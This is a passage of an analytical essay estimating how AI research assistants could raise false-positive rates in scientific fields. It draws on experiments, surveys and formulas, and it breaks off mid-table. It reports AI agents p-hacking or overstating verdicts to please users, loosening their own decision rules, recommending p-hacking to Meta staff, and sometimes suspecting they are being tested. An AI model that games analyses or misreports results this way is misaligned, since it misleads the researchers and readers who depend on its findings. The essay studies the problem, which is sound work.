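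The objection does limit what a true-or-false calculation can show. "No effect" has to mean an effect too small for the study to tell from zero, which makes α a little higher than its nominal value. An effect of half a standard error reaches significance in one direction or the other 7.9% of the time, rather than 5%. More importantly, the share of false findings depends on what counts as false. In the field from the earlier examples, 56% of positive findings are false, while by the sign test the figure is 4% or less in every dataset, provided nobody selects the analysis. Claims such as "56% of findings are false" therefore deserve less trust than comparisons of the same field with and without steering. Using more categories can help, as in a mixture of three types of study fitted to economics papers, but it also requires estimating more values.

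### How rarely null results appear

Estimates of how many null results are missing depend on whether one counts abstracts or individual results, since a paper can contain many results. Briggs and colleagues' figure of fewer than 2% is the share of political science abstracts that report only null findings. In a sample of 200 social-science papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims were significant, so about 10% were not.

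Neither figure gives the chance that a null result is published, because that also depends on how many null results researchers get. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated the two together. The last column of this table is the chance that a null result is published divided by the chance that a significant one is.

| Dataset | Significant, as reported | Significant, after correction | Relative chance that a null result appears |
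|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane medical reviews | 33% | 28% | 0.82 |
| Clinical trial registries | 44% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Cognitive neuroscience tests | 62% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Claims in SCORE papers | 87% | 47% | 0.12 |

The SCORE row shows how much a publication filter can raise the share of significant results in print. Suppose researchers get 100 results, of which 47 are significant. If all 47 appear in print but only 12% of the nonsignificant results do, readers see about 53 results, and 88% of them are significant.

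The rows differ partly because their numbers come from different sources. Registries require researchers to record outcomes that a journal article could leave out, and Cochrane reviewers look for results that the original authors didn't emphasise. Van Zwet and colleagues warn against using their estimates to compare publication bias between fields. Their model has one number for the whole filter, and many papers report several outcomes without indicating which one decided whether the paper was published. The relative chance is 0.08 for their most extreme dataset, which contains confidence intervals from medical journals, but authors may have reported some of the missing null results without an interval.

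Hiding null results doesn't by itself change the share of positive findings that are false. If 45 of 80 positive findings are false, that share is the same whether readers see all the null results or none. But hiding null results makes a field harder to judge from its journals, and it gives researchers a reason to keep searching when their first analysis finds no effect.

### How many studies use an assistant

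Surveys of AI use count the people who use it, but the model requires as input the share of studies that use it. The surveys also tend to count any use, including correcting grammar. An assistant that only corrects grammar can't raise the false-positive rate of an analysis, although it might still overstate the verdict.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a field uses AI research assistants. The company surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Agent use was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% among education researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely to use agents as tenured professors.

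The most common use of AI was for analysis. Among people who used coding agents, 97% had AI write code for analysing data, as did 77% of those who used AI without an agent. Only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose. If all the agent users are among the 81%, about 66% of respondents would have used AI to write analysis code. But that 66% includes anyone who asked a chatbot to fix one line of a regression, and the chatbot may never have been given a result it could skew.

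Anthropic recruited these people for a study that offered free access to its own product, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Other evidence suggests that agent use at the time could have been far lower. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, an analysis of scientists whose researcher IDs link to accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, put Claude Code use at about 2.1% in February 2026, and at no more than 3.4% in any field. That method probably misses a lot of researchers' private work. The true figure for that month may lie between the two estimates, and it has probably risen since. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, cites a global survey in which use of AI tools in general rose from 37% of researchers in 2024 to 58% in 2025.

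For science more broadly, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed use AI every day. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that only 7.2% of the 637 respondents said they used it rarely or never, but notes that they came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users. "AI" here also includes specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures. The scientists used these about as much as coding assistants, but a protein model receives no information about which result its user hopes for.

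Records of actual use avoid some of the problems with surveys, but they don't agree on how much of it is analysis:

- Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the general Claude apps and 48.1% in Claude Code, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.
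- Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.
- The publisher Elsevier's survey, in *How AI is transforming researchers daily work*, found that 38% use AI to analyse research data, compared with 61% who use it to find and summarise studies.

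The first two results may differ only because people choose different products for different jobs. The ChatGPT data also covered physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields, but no social science. Neither dataset shows what share of a field's studies relied on AI for the analysis, since one project can produce a hundred sessions and another none.

People check some of what AI gives them. In the ChatGPT data, scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Among Codreanu and colleagues' respondents who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Such checking should catch broken code and invented references, but it's less likely to catch a defensible analysis that happens to give the result the user wanted.

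For later calculations, reasonable low and high values for AI use are 0.20, the share of social scientists who regularly use coding agents, and 0.65, the share who have AI write analysis code. Both come from Anthropic's survey, so its selection problem affects both.

### Whether AI users write more papers

If people who use AI produce more studies than their colleagues, the share of studies done with AI will be higher than the share of researchers who use it. In Anthropic's survey, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and had started about 10% more empirical projects. If the 75% figure is taken at face value and 20% of researchers use agents, those researchers account for 30% of the papers. Among economists, 39% of whom use agents, the share would be 53%.

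There are good reasons to treat the survey's result with caution. The survey found no increase in journal submissions, perhaps because agents were too new for papers written with them to have been submitted yet, or because agents help more with starting a paper than with finishing one. Early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate these explanations.

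Older evidence has a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that natural scientists who adopted AI published more papers and that their work attracted more attention. It identified AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and covered decades in which AI mostly meant conventional machine learning. Papers with neural networks in their titles are not much like papers in which researchers let a chatbot choose the control variables and didn't disclose it.

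Co-authorship could matter more than individual productivity. If every paper has three authors, each with an independent 20% chance of being an agent user, 49% of papers have at least one. That person may not have run the analysis, but junior researchers use agents most and are also more likely to work directly with the data.

The number of studies a field produces may eventually depend little on how many researchers it has. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a topic and told them to make progress without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the two had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, and they estimated a full review would take months. Most of this work was theoretical, so the false-positive formula doesn't apply to it. But agents could work through public datasets in the same way, and then a handful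 of users could produce a large part of a field's studies.

More papers alone don't raise the share of findings that are false. If AI-assisted studies had the same prior, power and α as other studies, doubling their number would double both their true and false findings. If they differ, publishing more of them gives those differences more weight in the field's overall rate.

### Two reference fields

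The evidence allows a wide range of priors, so the later calculations use two contrasting fields rather than one average field. The weak field is the one from the earlier examples, with π = 0.10 and power of 0.35. The strong field has π = 0.50 and power of 0.80. Both are illustrations and start with α = 0.05 and no searching or steering. The replication rates in the last row assume replications with 90% power.

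| | Weak field | Strong field |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (π) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Positive results per 1,000 hypotheses | 80 | 425 |
| False positives among them | 45 | 25 |
| Share of false findings | 56% | 6% |
| Expected replication rate | 41% | 85% |

Neither field matches all the evidence. The weak field's replication rate of 41% is fairly close to the 49% that Tyner and colleagues found, but only 8% of its results are significant, whereas the lowest average that van Zwet and colleagues estimated for any dataset is 28%. In the strong field, 42.5% of results are significant, which is well within van Zwet and colleagues' range, but its results should replicate far more often than those of real fields do.

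P-hacking by human researchers could explain part of the mismatch. If everyone in the weak field searched to a depth of five, 29% of its results would be significant, but its expected replication rate would also fall to 29%. That is too low to match SCORE and a little below the 35% found in psychology in 2015. The spread of power that van Zwet and colleagues describe is probably a better explanation, since a field full of real but weakly tested effects would produce plenty of significant results, of which only about half would replicate.

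The weak field is best thought of as exploratory research, where people test many long shots with small samples, and the strong field as research that tests well-supported ideas with adequate samples. Most disciplines contain some of both. Starting at α = 0.05 gives both fields a lower share of false findings than real ones have. In the weak field, this leaves assistants more room to raise that share, because p-hacking by researchers would already have brought it closer to its 90% ceiling.

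## Measuring how far assistants bend an analysis

Both reference fields start with a false-positive rate of 5%. How far assistants raise it depends on how often they steer an analysis (s), how deeply they search when they do (m), and how often they present a null result as a finding (u). Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this behaviour by giving AI agents a dataset and a question, varying what the prompt reveals about the user's beliefs or wishes, and comparing the results.

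A prompt can shift an agent's estimates, its verdict, or both. The search model represents shifted estimates by m, while the bias term u better represents shifted verdicts. Rerunning the code won't reveal a shifted estimate, because it reproduces the same number, but readers can detect a shifted verdict by comparing it with the numbers reported beside it.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues provide the clearest sign that merely stating a belief can shift estimates. One of their four questions was about immigration. The others were whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, for a total of 160 runs. All the agents used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and every prompt asked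 for a rigorous analysis.

Opposing agents reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams with known views that had analysed the same survey. The estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed on average by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents differed much more than the human teams in statistical significance, which is what makes a study count as a positive finding. Their average z-values differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

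These results don't give a false-positive rate, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, and one group of agents could be roughly right. So Miao and colleagues also made a version of the data with no effect in it. They shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which broke any link with welfare attitudes but kept the rest of the data intact. The opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points, 40% of the gap on the real data. A chance pattern from the shuffling would push both groups in the same direction, so the gap has to come from the analysis.

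That makes the shuffled data the most useful part of the experiment for estimating m. Miao and colleagues report the gap between the groups rather than the share of agents that found a significant effect, but the share can be roughly estimated from the gap. Suppose each group shifted its estimates by half the gap, 0.4 points, towards its own belief. The average 95% confidence interval on the real data was 1.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.36 points, so the shift is 1.1 standard errors. If the estimates otherwise vary only through sampling error, 20% of agents would report a significant effect in the direction they favour, compared with 2.5% for a single planned test. In the search model, a depth of about four gives a false-positive rate of roughly 20%. The agents' true rate could be quite different, since the standard errors may not be the same on shuffled data and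 the agents' choices add variation of their own.

The agents' logs record the choices that produced the gap. The agents could choose among several measures of immigration. Analyses using the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, tended to give negative results, while those using the flow of new arrivals more often gave positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the recorded choices, the agents leaned towards options that tended to favour their belief, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers still saw similar gaps when they fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance, so that the agents could vary only things like samples, controls and statistical methods. They also saw similar gaps with a different agent, Codex running GPT-5.4.

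The gap was nearly absent in the first round and grew as the agents reacted to their results, which matters for m. A researcher who asks for only one regression may get a nearly unbiased answer from an agent that would have drifted by the tenth request. A rule about which model to report would not prevent that drift.

Reviewers would have caught little of this. The reported gaps come entirely from the 86% of analyses that passed the AI review, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Like journal readers, they saw a summary of one analysis, and usually the analysis was sound. They could not see the other 99 models, each of which had cost less than two cents. (Miao and colleagues also propose a statistic called the m-value, which has nothing to do with search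 depth.)

### A stated belief that changed little

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey programme and almost the same question, but found that stating a belief in the prompt barely changed the estimates. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. One prompt was neutral, and another began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, if anything slightly away from the stated belief. The human teams' estimates did differ in the expected direction, averaging −0.013 for the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 for the middle third.

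The belief did change how the agents worked. Claude Code tended to include more countries and use simpler models, while Codex added fixed effects and an earlier survey wave. But these changes didn't push the results in a consistent direction. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Pooling the agents for illustration gives a rise from 5 of 40 to 9 of 40, as if the belief had turned 11% of null verdicts into support (u = 0.11). The margin of error for u runs from zero to about 0.3.

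Part of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from what they measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every model in a run, about 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex. Miao and colleagues' main comparison used only the model that each agent chose to report. If an agent fits 50 models and reports the most favourable one, the average across all 50 hardly changes. This difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in Miao and colleagues' experiment already appeared in each round's averages, before any agent had picked a result.

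Alizadeh and colleagues were also looking for a smaller effect, because they compared an anti-immigration agent with a neutral one. Comparing a pro-immigration agent with an anti-immigration one should give roughly twice the difference.

The procedure seems the most likely reason the results differ. Miao and colleagues' agents revised their approach over ten rounds, each of which began with a reminder of their perspective. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents read the belief once, wrote a research plan and carried it out. Belief had little effect in that experiment, and it also had little effect in the first round of the longer procedure, where the two designs are most alike. The models differ as well, however, and Opus 4.7 may be harder to sway than Sonnet 4.6. Running both sets of models through both procedures would separate the effect of the procedure from that of the model.

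If the procedure is what matters, the way researchers work with an assistant will affect m. A researcher who hands over a plan and collects the output is closer to Alizadeh and colleagues' setup, while one who spends an afternoon reacting to each table the agent produces is closer to the ten rounds.

### Instructions to find an effect

A user can also ask for a result outright. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 640 sessions, using data from four published political science papers with null or nearly null results. According to the summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and even when the user explicitly asked for significant results, which they refused to produce because they considered it scientific misconduct. Asher and Malzahn's research group acknowledges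 in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* that those refusals were not robust. When the agents did search for significant results, they inflated the estimates more in studies whose design left more choices open.

Miao and colleagues cite this study together with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), and conclude from both that standard or directional framing alone shifts estimates only modestly. That conclusion supports a low m for most everyday requests, but it is hard to reconcile with the false-positive rates of 54% and above that Gunsilius and colleagues found. The results may differ because Gunsilius and colleagues' agents had nine outcomes to choose from, whereas a published study comes with a main outcome and a conventional way to analyse it. The wording of the request may also matter. A request for a compelling finding doesn't sound like misconduct,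 and it resembles the goal-conditioned requests that Allen and Peterson describe.

When Claude Code was instructed to favour the hypothesis, its supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of this increase to missing decision rules. In 12 of the 20 runs, Claude Code never stated what would count as support, and it found support in at least 10 of those 12.

But their counts suggest that missing rules explain only some of the supportive verdicts. If 18 runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have found support. Under the neutral prompt, both supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so none of the runs with a rule found support. Alizadeh and colleagues identified three runs in which the agent loosened its criterion. In one, it adopted a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the right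 direction, whether or not they were significant. So stating a rule in advance may not help much if the agent can choose an easy one.

### Verdicts when there is nothing to search

Balani and Panda's own experiment separated a language model's interpretation of results from its choice of analysis by giving it a finished summary and asking what the results meant. They wrote four summaries: a genuine effect, a confounded result that failed a robustness check, a null result from a study large enough to detect an effect, and a null result from a study with only 24 observations. They paired each summary with each of four instructions, which told the model to be neutral, be honest, be brutally critical, or look as hard as possible for positive evidence. They collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all, and used a second model to compare every response with the correct interpretation.

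Asking for positive evidence almost never produced a false positive. For the confounded result and the large null study, none of the 60 responses got the substance wrong. All 30 responses for the small null study did, but usually by calling the result a credible null when the study was too small to tell, rather than by claiming an effect. The judge found that only five of all 480 responses made the results sound better than they were. Even if all five came from the 90 cases where the model looked for positive evidence in data that didn't soundly support an effect, u would be below 0.06.

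This result probably differs from Claude Code's 18 verdicts out of 20 because the models had different amounts of material to work with. Claude Code had dozens of regressions, and about a quarter of its estimates were significant in the direction the hypothesis predicted. Balani and Panda's null summaries contained nothing similar. If overstated verdicts depend on mixed evidence, u would rise with m rather than being a fixed property of an assistant, because a longer search turns up more results that support the hypothesis.

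The brutally critical instruction reduced accuracy more. It led the model to dismiss the genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing reasons such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. In the formula, this lowers power instead of raising α. A researcher who asks for harsh critiques only of unwelcome results could miss real effects this way.

Tone changed far more often than substance. When the model looked for positive evidence in the large null study, the judge found a change of tone in 90% of responses and no factual errors. It is hard to know what a reader would conclude from those responses, since the judge considered so few of the same 480 too positive. A false-positive rate can't capture the effects of tone.

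An assistant's misreading of results can also look like flattery. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, recounts trials in which Claude Code interpreted basic regression results incorrectly but provocatively, as though guessing what he wanted to hear. He suspects the underlying problem is that interpreting statistical output is hard for language models to learn. If so, some of the errors should also go against the user's hopes, and an experiment would have to test both directions to distinguish misreading from flattery.

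### False positives without a favourite result

An assistant can raise the false-positive rate even when the user has no preference. When the question was neutral, the false-positive rate in He and colleagues' experiments was still 11.1% after searching, and it ranged only from 9.6% to 12.5% across the models. Relative to the nominal 5%, this corresponds to a search depth (m) of 2.3, though some of the excess was there before any search. This is the most direct measurement of m for randomised experiments with one outcome, which leave an agent few choices.

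Poor statistical judgement is another source of error. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests on real scientific data, in which the agent has to choose the method itself. In one example, GPT-5.4 identified outliers but used a linear regression anyway and reported a relationship. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to outliers, did not find one. Mistakes like this raise α regardless of which result the user wants. A better model should make fewer of them, but it could still be just as sycophantic.

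An open-ended request can also prompt a search. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If such a dataset had ten unrelated variables, there would be 45 pairs to test. Assuming the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower 58% of the time. The agent called its analysis exploratory, but a user could easily leave that out of a paper.

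Agents given the same prompt also disagree with one another. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. Their results varied considerably because they chose different measures of the same concepts. This variation can cause false positives even if no agent favours the user, because the user can run an agent several times and keep the answer they like best. Anyone who checked the log of a single run would find an honest attempt. Under Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs and Codex in 15%. If those rates hold, a user who ran Claude Code five times would get at least one supportive verdict 41% of the time, and a user who ran Codex five times would get one 56% of the time.

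Papers written entirely by AI agents could help separate sycophancy from p-hacking habits that the models already have. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an analysis of 651 papers from the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project, in which AI agents estimated the effects of real programmes without human guidance. The author used Claude Code to extract the papers and an OpenAI model to check them for signs of p-hacking. The agents had no user to please, so any p-hacking would have to come from the models' own habits, perhaps learned from the published literature, and would also affect the unsteered AI-assisted studies. Because the papers use real data, where the true effects are unknown, a cluster of results just below p = 0.05 would be evidence of p-hacking but wouldn't show how many of the findings are false.

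### People who want a positive result

Almost all this evidence comes from experimenters posing as users. The exception is *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, in which Meta staff describe the agent that sometimes recommended p-hacking to the company's employees. Some users also asked it for a favourable time window or a reason to drop a bad day, and it occasionally complied.

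This happened even though separate code calculates every number and the agent only chooses which procedures to run and in what order. That design prevents invented figures, but an agent can still p-hack by choosing which days to count.

Dropping a single bad day can more than double the rate of false positives. For example, if a change has no effect and the data are equally noisy each day, 2.5% of 14-day tests would normally show a significant improvement. If the agent always removes the worst day, about 6% would. Letting it remove a second day, or try other metrics and time windows, would raise the rate further.

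Meta's report doesn't give the number of sessions with p-hacking, so a steering rate can't be calculated from it. The rate over all requests seems low, since many requests left little room for steering. Retrieving and analysing results made up 45% of requests, most of them simple look-ups, and another 15% were questions about what a metric means. But the model uses the share of studies that an assistant steers. A study may involve 50 harmless look-ups and one decision about which days to exclude, and steering that one decision can be enough to steer the study.

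A company's A/B tests also differ from academic research. The platform records the dates and metrics, and the company itself bears the loss if it launches a useless feature. A university researcher with a private dataset and a temporary contract has less oversight and perhaps more reason to search for a significant result.

### Gaps in the evidence

Few of the experiments use data in which the correct answer is known to be no effect. The exceptions are the experiments by He and colleagues and by Gunsilius and colleagues, and one part of the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues used a survey question that has no agreed answer, although only 8 of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, which is close to the agents' rate under a neutral prompt. The four papers that Asher and colleagues used reported null or nearly null results, which is good evidence,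 but not proof, that an inflated estimate is wrong.

Much of the evidence also comes from studies of immigration and welfare. Two of the main experiments use the same survey programme, which offers an unusually wide choice of outcomes, countries and immigration measures. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern on three other questions, but ran the shuffled-data test only for immigration. A typical laboratory experiment with one planned outcome is probably closer to He and colleagues' setting.

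Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments. The most recent study, by He and colleagues in November 2026, included several small models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and versions of Google's Gemma 4. The models in that study had similar error rates, which suggests that a newer model would do about as well on a task with so few choices. On tasks with more freedom, there is little basis for predicting how a newer model would do. Claude Code and Codex responded very differently to the same instruction to favour a hypothesis, so the average behaviour of today's agents may not match that of the next one.

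Newer models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Free Systems cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos Preview model suspected a test in about 29% of evaluation transcripts. Free Systems is now testing whether agents p-hack less when told in the prompt that people will log, publish and review their reasoning. If they do, p-hacking rates in obviously artificial tests could be lower than in ordinary use.

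### From experiments to inputs

The table lists the results that give at least a rough value for m or u. The conversions are illustrative, and the results come from different measures and different data.

| Experiment | What the prompt conveyed | Result | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A neutral question about significance | 11.1% false positives | m = 2.3 |
| Miao and colleagues, shuffled data | A belief, repeated every round | Gap of 0.8 points between opposing agents | m = 4 |
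| Gunsilius and colleagues | A request for a compelling finding | 54% to 98% false positives | m = 15 to 76 |
| Balani and Panda | An instruction to look hard for positive evidence | At most 5 of 90 responses too positive | u below 0.06 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, both agents | A belief, stated once | Supportive verdicts rose from 5 to 9 of 40 | u = 0.11 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | An instruction to favour the hypothesis | Supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5 of 20 | u = 0.12 |
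| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | The same instruction | Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 of 20 | u = 0.89 |

Not all of these figures should be multiplied by a separate steering rate. The 11.1% in the first row is already an average over every session, including those in which the model's search made no difference, so multiplying it by a steering rate would count those sessions twice. The same 11.1% would result if the model searched to a depth of 2.3 in every session, or to a depth of five in about a third of sessions and not at all in the rest.

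For overstated verdicts, only the product of s and u affects the false-positive rate, α. The rate rises by the same amount whether an assistant steers every study and turns 11% of null results into findings, or steers 11% of studies and turns every null result in them into a finding.

A field's steering rate also depends on how often researchers reveal what they hope to find, which none of these experiments measured. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the researchers who use an assistant reveal this, and that the assistant turns a null result into a finding for between 11% and 89% of them, the lowest and highest effects on verdicts in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. The steering rate would then be between about 0.05 and 0.45. The upper value is better read as a limit than a forecast, because it assumes that revealing a hope always has the same effect as an explicit instruction to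 favour the hypothesis.

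## Working out the field-wide shift

In the simplest version of the estimate, an assistant steers a share a × s of a field's studies, and those studies have the error rates of a search of depth m. All other studies keep the rates they had before. The field's false-positive rate and power are then weighted averages:

α (field) = (1 − as) × α + as × [1 − (1−α)^m]

power (field) = (1 − as) × (1−β) + as × [1 − β^m]

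These two quantities replace α and 1−β in the formula for the predictive value. The expression in square brackets is the earlier result for m independent tests.

The calculations in this section are illustrative. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that steered and unsteered studies test equally plausible hypotheses, that each study ends in one positive or null result, and that nobody searched before assistants arrived.

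### Recovering search depth from data with no effect

Nobody can observe m directly, but experimenters can count how often an agent reports an effect in data that contain none. If that rate is F, and a single test has a false-positive rate of 5%, then

m = ln(1 − F) / ln(0.95)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 30% gives ln(0.70) / ln(0.95), or about 7. If the 30% comes from only 100 datasets, its margin of error runs from about 21% to 40%, so m could be anywhere from 5 to 10.

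The table applies the formula to the four agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding about a fictional employment programme. The agents often added warnings to their reports, and in some they wrote in the opening lines that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The last column counts the reports that opened this way as null results.

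| Agent | Significant findings | Equivalent m | Tests the agent counted (median) | m without disclaimed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 | 90 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 | 312 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 | 342 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 | 378 | 6 |

The agents that counted the most tests had the lowest m, so ranking the four by test count would have put them in reverse order. The table also shows how much m depends on the researcher. For Sonnet, m is about 6 if the researcher takes its disclaimers seriously and 26 if the researcher deletes them and keeps the p-value.

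Simulated data may lead agents to false findings in ways that real data don't, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published economics papers. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of them (a workplace wellness programme and a financial information video for mothers) and added an invented treatment to the third, a consumer survey. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 such datasets, for an m of about 69, close to its 76 on the simulated data.

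The formula assumes that all the excess false positives come from searching, which seems right for these agents. When the researchers ran programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for the employment trial on fresh data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The code was sound, and the excess false positives came from choosing which analysis to report.

Other agents make both kinds of error. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex on eleven real datasets, with every column shuffled to remove any relationships. Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each dataset on a scale from 0 to 100. It sometimes relied on whichever test was most favourable, which is searching, and sometimes read too much into estimates that weren't significant, which belongs in the bias term u. A rate based on verdicts would convert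 both errors into m.

This mixing does little harm to the estimate of false positives, because putting m back into the search formula returns the rate the experiment measured. It matters more for power, because an m inflated by misread results would make the agent seem to find real effects that it never looked for.

### The weak field and the strong field

Suppose the assistant steers half of the studies that use it (s = 0.5), to a depth of five. Both values are pessimistic but plausible. The steering rate is slightly above the upper limit of 0.45 calculated earlier, and a depth of five is close to that of the two Claude models when researchers heed the disclaimers. AI use (a) is either 0.2 or 0.8. The higher value is above the 0.65 from Anthropic's survey, to allow for growth since early 2026.

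In the weak field at a = 0.8, the assistant steers 40% of studies. The false-positive rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 22.6%, or 12.0%, and power is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 88.4%, or 56.4%. The table gives the results per 1,000 hypotheses. The last column shows the results if searching finds no additional real effects.

| | No steering | a = 0.2 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.8, no added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak field** | | | | |
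| False positives | 45 | 61 | 108 | 108 |
| True positives | 35 | 40 | 56 | 35 |
| Share of false findings | 56% | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| **Strong field** | | | | |
| False positives | 25 | 34 | 60 | 60 |
| True positives | 400 | 410 | 440 | 400 |
| Share of false findings | 6% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

At a = 0.8, the number of false positives per study rises about 2.4-fold in both fields, because the rise depends only on a, s, m and α. But the share of false findings doubles in the strong field and rises by less than a fifth in the weak one.

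The false share grows by a larger factor in the strong field for two reasons. First, only 6% of findings there are false to begin with, so 2.4 times as many false positives more than doubles the share. In the weak field, 56% are already false, so the share can't double without exceeding 100%. Second, searching raises the weak field's power from 35% to 56%, and the additional true findings offset much of the effect of the extra false positives. Studies in the strong field already detect 80% of real effects, so searching can add relatively few true findings there.

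The weak field's rate of false findings still rises more in percentage points, by 10 compared with 6 for the strong field. Which comparison is more useful depends on the reader. A doctor who relies on a strong field's findings will encounter twice as many false ones as before. Readers of the weak field should already have been doubting most findings.

Steering also changes which fields have mostly false findings. Pollanen shows that most findings are false when the prior is below α / (α + power), which is 12.5% at the weak field's error rates. Steering at a = 0.8 raises this threshold to 18%, or to 26% if searching adds no power. At that level of steering, a field where a fifth of the hypotheses are true would have mostly false findings only if searching adds no power.

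So it matters whether searching finds real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna on 99 versions of the employment trial in which the programme did raise employment, by an amount that a single planned test would detect 79% of the time. The agent reported a significant result every time, but in 12 cases the result concerned an outcome that the programme hadn't affected. The agent therefore found a real effect 88% of the time, 9 points above the planned test's rate. The search formula, with m = 76, predicts a gain of 21 points.

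On that evidence, the true figure for the strong field lies between the last two columns, which differ by only a point. For the weak field they differ by 10 points, and this experiment gives little evidence about which column is closer, because its planned test already had high power. The 12 wrong outcomes also point to an error that the model leaves out, in which a study of a real effect ends in a false finding about something else.

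### When AI users produce more studies

If a share p of researchers use AI, and each of them produces k times as many studies as a colleague who doesn't, AI use measured by studies is

a = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 1.75, the figure for working papers in Anthropic's survey, AI users produce 30% of the studies if they are 20% of researchers, and 76% if they are 65%. In the weak field, the false share at 20% adoption is then 62% instead of 60%. At 80% adoption, AI users produce 87.5% of the studies, and the false share stays at 66%. Higher output makes little difference to the false share once most researchers use AI.

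If 80% of researchers each produce 75% more studies, a field that used to test 1,000 hypotheses a year now tests 1,600. In the weak field, false findings rise from 45 to 183 a year and true ones from 35 to 93. If other researchers can replicate 20 findings a year, the share of positive results they check falls from a quarter to 7%.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that AI agents that analyse data can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, though it gives no rate for this. An agent that writes software can run the program, see it fail and try again, but an agent that analyses data has only the dataset, so someone has to run a new experiment to find out whether its conclusion holds.

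### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the weak field with a = 0.8, s = 0.5 and m = 5, and changes one input at a time. The values for m are the lowest and highest from the experiments that reported a false-positive rate.

| Input changed | No steering | With steering | With steering, no added power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 66% | 76% |
| AI use, a = 0.2 | 56% | 60% | 63% |
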